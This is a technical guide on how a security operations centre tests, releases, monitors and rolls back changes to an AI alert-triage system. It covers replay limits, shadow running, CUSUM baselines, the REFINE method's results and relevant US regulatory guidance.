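The first test is a replay of 100 threats and 300 harmless alerts. Before running it, the SOC sets a limit for verdict changes in each direction, based on how much the unchanged system varies between replays. It might allow at most two threats to change from "escalate" to "close" and at most ten harmless alerts to change the other way. If the new version closes one more threat and escalates two more harmless alerts, it passes. An analyst still reviews the newly closed threat, since it may reveal a type of attack that the new prompt handles badly.

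Next, the new version runs beside the live one for two weeks. It judges the same alerts, but nobody acts on its verdicts, and it can't write to the live system's memory. Checking for a permissive shift takes the least extra work at this stage, because the old version still escalates the alerts that the new one would close, and analysts investigate them anyway. Each week there are 100 such alerts, 99 of them harmless and one a threat. The change is therefore worthwhile if the SOC weights a miss less than 99 times as heavily as a false escalation. This estimate is rough, because two threats in two weeks would be compatible with a true average of more than three a week.

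The live system has closed the alerts that only the new version would escalate, so analysts have to review them, or a random sample of them, as extra work.

The SOC then lets the new version decide a random 10% of alerts for two weeks. Related alerts, such as those from the same account or device, should go to the same version. This stage can reveal problems that silent running hides, such as confusing explanations or an error in the link to the case-management software. Both versions also handle alerts from the same attack waves, so the comparison is fairer than one between different weeks.

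A share this small can reveal only large shifts in the escalation rate. If bursts of alerts double the ordinary standard deviation, the difference between the two versions' rates has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points over two weeks. The expected drop from 5.9% to 4.9% would be too small to distinguish from noise, but a drop to 1.8%, as in the permissive shift, would be obvious. Such a shift would cause two or three extra missed threats at this stage, compared with 24 if the new version had handled every alert.

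After full release, a watch period begins. The charts should use a provisional centre of 4.9%, the escalation rate predicted from silent running. If they kept the old centre of 5.9%, the approved change would trigger the downward CUSUM in about the fourth week. Analysts should also review more closed alerts than usual, and the old version should stay ready to run.

At the end, someone other than the engineer should check the change against the limits set at the start, then approve or reverse it. Bank regulators call this kind of independent review "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes it as critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have the standing to bring about changes.

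A rollback has to restore the whole configuration, because an old prompt may behave differently with a new model. The SOC should replay past alerts through the restored version to confirm that its verdicts match the earlier ones. It should then run the alerts that the rejected version closed through the restored version and have analysts investigate any that the restored version escalates.

### REFINE's condition for release

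*REFINE*, developed at Baidu, applies a stricter limit than the one in this example. It rejects any version of the agent's instructions that causes the agent to miss a threat in a development set of 100 past alerts.

The method first has a language model analyse the whole development set and draft the instructions. It then revises them using batches of five alerts, giving priority to missed threats, with up to three rounds of revision per batch. It discards any revision that misses a threat in its own batch and tests the rest on all 100 alerts. *REFINE* then picks the most accurate version that missed no threats. In one run, it rejected a version with 94% accuracy that missed one of eight threats and chose one with 91% accuracy that caught them all.

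If no version qualifies within 1,000 test verdicts, the alerts go to human analysts. Chen and colleagues never needed this fallback in the main experiment, where all three runs for each alert type produced a qualifying version. When they removed either the opening analysis or the priority for missed threats, none of the three runs on alerts about suspicious programs produced one.

The group then tested the chosen versions on 150 later alerts of each type. The table gives averages over three runs. The shares of harmless alerts closed are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

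| Alert type | Threats in development set | Threats in later set | Harmless alerts closed, development | Harmless alerts closed, later | Threats caught later | Threats caught later without the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 50 | 66 | 56% | 34% | 100% | 98% |
| Suspicious programs | 40 | 60 | 61% | 76% | 81% | 77% |
| Theft of password hashes | 8 | 19 | 90% | 47% | 100% | 83% |
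| Remote-control traffic | 9 | 5 | 99% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

On suspicious programs, *REFINE* achieved a recall (the share of threats caught) of 0.807. Chen and colleagues point out that two rival methods for improving instructions scored lower, at 0.49 and 0.58. But the same agent with no such instructions reached 0.773, so *REFINE* caught only about two more of the 60 threats.

A perfect score on few threats is weak evidence. Catching eight out of eight would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 31%, even for a version chosen without looking at the results. *REFINE* also chooses the version because of its score, which makes the score an even more optimistic estimate.

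For password-hash alerts, the agent failed in the safer direction, by not closing harmless alerts. Chen and colleagues traced the problem to new software, such as security tools and employees' applications. About 88% of the later harmless alerts came from programs absent from the development set. The agent correctly closed 87.5% of harmless alerts from familiar programs but only 47.4% of those from new ones. For alerts about suspicious programs, however, it failed by closing threats, so the condition for release doesn't guarantee that a version will fail in the safer direction.

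*REFINE* gives two triggers for revision after deployment. One is a missed threat in a sample of closed alerts, and the other is a significant fall in accuracy, for example to more than two standard deviations below a rolling baseline. The experiments didn't test either trigger.

In the worked example, the first trigger would be too sensitive. A random sample of 500 closed alerts a week contains at least one threat in 23% of baseline weeks, so the trigger would start about 12 revisions a year even if nothing had changed. A SOC could investigate every missed threat individually but revise the system only when the estimated miss rate rises. The accuracy trigger is not sensitive enough, since it can miss both a permissive shift and a slow decline.

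### Resetting the baseline

A SOC should reset the baseline when it has accepted a lasting change and knows its cause. The change may be a newly approved version of the triage system, a permanent new detection rule or a new policy for analysts. The SOC should never reset the baseline because of an unexplained shift, however often the chart signals, since that would remove the only warning.

The watch period should also last at least eight weeks, to collect enough data for the new baseline, though a clearly harmful version should be withdrawn sooner. The weekly standard deviation is 0.47 points, so a four-week average has a standard error of about 0.24 points, as large as the CUSUM's weekly allowance. An eight-week average has a standard error of 0.17 points.

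The SOC should change only the affected part of the baseline. If a new rule has altered the mix of alerts, the SOC can update each type's share of alerts and keep the old escalation rate for each type.

### Comparing each version with the first

Small shifts can add up even if every change passes its test. Suppose each month's change raises the miss rate by one percentage point. If verdicts don't vary between runs, such a change passes a limit of two newly closed threats in 100 about 92% of the time. After twelve changes, the miss rate has risen from 5% to 17%, the same as in the permissive shift. The chance that all twelve pass is about 37%.

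A direct comparison with the first approved version would almost certainly reveal the total change. On average, it would show 12 newly closed threats in 100, and the chance of seeing two or fewer is about 0.03%. The SOC should therefore set one limit on the change from the previous version and another on the change from the first.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles medical devices in a similar way. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can get advance approval of a plan for future changes to an AI-enabled device. Some new devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has such a plan, the FDA must compare the new device with the version it authorised before any changes under the plan. A modified version can become the standard for comparison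 only after its own full submission.

A SOC could likewise keep its first approved version as the reference and replace it only after a full review that includes new blind verdicts from analysts. It should save the first version's verdicts on the alerts in the permanent part of the replay set, because the provider may withdraw the model.

*REFINE* has no such reference because each revision starts again from recent alerts to avoid outdated labels. A SOC can instead keep the old alerts for comparison only and correct their labels when the policy changes.

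### Reading the signals together

The results from any one monitoring method can have several explanations, but the combined results usually leave only one. The table assumes that analysts in the comparison don't see the system's verdict. Its patterns follow from how each signal works, and no study has tested them together.

| Live escalation rate | Rates by alert type | Replay | Disagreement with analysts | Misses among closed alerts | Probable cause | Action |
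|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up in most types | Flips mostly to "escalate" | More over-escalations, fewer over-closures | Same or fewer | System has become more aggressive | Check workload, then adjust or reverse |
| Down | Down in most types | Flips mostly to "close" | More over-closures, fewer over-escalations | More | System has become more permissive | Reverse at once and recheck recent closures |
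| Any | Mixed | Threats flip to "close", harmless alerts to "escalate" | More of both | More | System has lost ability | Reverse and look for the fault |
| Up | Up in the types under attack | No change | Both rates unchanged | More, at the same miss rate | Attack wave | Keep the version, add analysts and leave the period out of the baseline |
| Up or down | Unchanged | No change | Unchanged within types | Unchanged within types | New detection rule or alert mix | Check the rule and update the mix |
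| Almost unchanged | Slightly down where alerts depend on one log source | No change with stored evidence, flips to "close" with live tools | More over-closures | More | Failed tool or missing logs | Send affected alerts to analysts, repair the source and rerun |
| Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged | No change | More over-closures in one type | More | New attack technique | Send that type to analysts, add examples to the replay set and revise |
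| Unchanged | Unchanged | No change | Changes in either direction | May seem to change | Analysts' standards have changed | Check the policy log and have analysts re-read old cases |

When a chart signals, the most useful next step is usually a replay, which takes hours rather than weeks and separates the first three causes in the table from the rest. If verdicts have flipped but the change log lists no change, the provider may have updated the model.

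Two changes can also offset each other in the overall escalation rate, for example if a team releases a triage version that escalates more alerts in the same week as a detection rule that produces mostly harmless ones. Releasing changes one at a time makes this less likely.

### Why permissive shifts need a faster response

A false escalation stops doing harm once someone closes it, but a missed threat can do more harm the longer an intruder stays in the network.

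The SOC should reverse a permissive change as soon as more threats flip to "close" in a replay than the limit allows. Proof from reviews of closed alerts could take about nine weeks in the worked example, whereas a mistaken reversal only brings back the earlier workload.

With an aggressive shift, the SOC can usually take a few days to find out whether the extra escalations include real threats, but it shouldn't wait much longer. The shift in the worked example adds 297 false escalations a week, which at 15 minutes each take about 74 hours, or the full working time of two analysts. If the queue grows so long that real threats wait in it, the SOC has to respond as fast as it would to a permissive shift.

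A SOC can also build this difference into its charts, for example by setting the CUSUM's threshold at four standard deviations for falls in the escalation rate and five for rises. It would then detect a fall of one standard deviation after about eight weeks instead of ten, and the two thresholds together would produce roughly one false alarm every five years.

### Choosing a response on a limited budget

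Analysts' time limits how thoroughly a SOC can investigate before it acts. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, treat the choice of response as a budgeting problem. Their software, Drift2Act, chooses among seven actions, each with an assumed cost:

| Action | Cost in units |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Recalibrate the scores | 0.2 |
| Hand some cases to people | 0.3 |
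| Adapt the model to recent inputs | 1 |
| Restore an earlier version | 1.5 |
| Retrain | 12 |
| Request labels | 0.05 per label |

Drift2Act estimates what kind of drift is under way from unlabelled data and any labels that have arrived. It also labels a small random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper limit for the current error rate. The limit remains valid however often the software checks it. While the limit is below 20%, Drift2Act uses actions that need few resources. Above 20%, it hands cases to people and schedules a restoration or retraining. It waits a minimum time before repeating a restoration or retraining.

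Lamaakal and colleagues tested this on streams of images with delayed labels. On tissue images from several hospitals, a monitor that only raised alarms cost 3.2 units and exceeded the error limit 46 times. Drift2Act cost 24.6 units and never exceeded it. Without its calculated upper limit, Drift2Act cost 18.7 units and exceeded the error limit seven times. Retraining on a fixed schedule cost the most, at 41.5 units, and still exceeded the error limit nine times.

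The same rule would fail in triage if a SOC applied it to overall error. All four states in the worked example have error rates below 8%, including the permissive one. The SOC would need a limit on the share of threats among closed alerts. To show that this share is below 0.1%, analysts would have to review at least 3,000 closed alerts without finding a threat. At 0.05 units per label, the review would cost 150 units, a hundred times as much as restoring an earlier version. These prices are assumptions, but they support reversing a suspect change before investigating it.

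The waiting times are also worth copying, because if a SOC switches versions every few days, no version handles enough alerts for a fair comparison. Urgent reversals should be exempt from the wait.

### When the provider changes the model

Some changes happen without a proposal. For example, if the provider of a hosted model changes it without notice, the SOC can't test the new version before it goes live.

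A SOC can run a cheap check every hour and also replay perhaps 50 borderline alerts a day. The daily replay would cost about $2,000 a year at AIDA's cost per alert. When either check detects a change, the SOC should open a change record dated to the last normal result and run the full replay. If the new model stays within the limits for verdict changes, the SOC can approve it retrospectively and begin a watch period.

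If the model fails, there may be no old version to restore, so the SOC needs a tested fallback, such as a dated version of another provider's model or a model that runs on the SOC's own computers. Until the fallback is ready, the system can close only the alert types whose replay results haven't changed and send the rest to analysts. Adjusting the prompt to compensate is another change and needs its own replay.

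Features added by vendors pose a similar problem. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that a participant in a government workshop said rapid vendor releases make it harder to check new features before use. A contract can help by requiring advance notice, a dated version number and a period in which the old version remains available.

### Which official rules apply to a SOC

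Of the US documents most relevant to these procedures, SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the only one that directly binds some SOCs. Federal agencies must apply it to their information systems, with stricter requirements for systems whose failure could do more harm. Some contractors must also follow it under their contracts.

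Control CM-3 requires an organisation to decide which types of change it controls, review and approve or reject each proposed change, and keep records. CM-4 requires it to analyse a change's effects on security and privacy before making it. Neither control limits how many verdicts a change may alter. Since CM-3 lets the organisation define what it covers, a federal SOC should list changes to prompts, models, thresholds and memory among those it controls.

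NIST is preparing guidance on applying the catalogue to AI. A draft outline from NIST (2026) for predictive AI, such as software that forecasts equipment failures, includes CM-4 and proposes adding CM-3 and separate test environments. NIST now calls the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, following an executive order in September 2026. The project's guidance for AI agents, the type of AI closest to many new triage systems, is still at the proposal stage.

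NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework calls for post-deployment monitoring plans that include change management, but it gives no numerical limits. A presentation by NIST (2026) lists among the agency's tasks revising the framework to remove references to subjects such as misinformation.

The report by Rao and colleagues, published by NIST in March 2026, doesn't fill this gap either. It lists unsolved problems drawn from three workshops and 87 papers, but sets no requirements. Participants asked for performance baselines and for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or correction. One said it was unclear what organisations plan to do once they detect an anomaly. SOCs therefore have to set their own limits.

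The bank guidance is also only a template. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued it in April 2026 to replace their 2011 guidance. They describe it as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and say they won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. It excludes generative and agentic AI, so it doesn't cover triage by a language-model agent. A classifier that scores alerts, however, could fall within its definition of a model.

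According to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the regulators plan to request information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. They had not yet done so in July, when the consultancy Charles River Associates published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The most useful principle for a SOC that buys its triage system is that a bank should monitor a vendor's model and compare its results with real outcomes, even if it can't see the code or training data.

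The FDA's rules apply to makers of medical devices, not SOCs, but their structure suits routine changes to a triage system. Under these rules, a plan describes the intended changes, the tests and the risks. In the December 2024 version of its guidance, the FDA also asks for acceptance criteria set in advance and treats failure to meet them as a departure from the plan. A SOC could approve a similar plan once for weekly memory updates or small threshold adjustments. Changes that pass the agreed replay could then go live without a separate meeting, and any that fail would need a full review.
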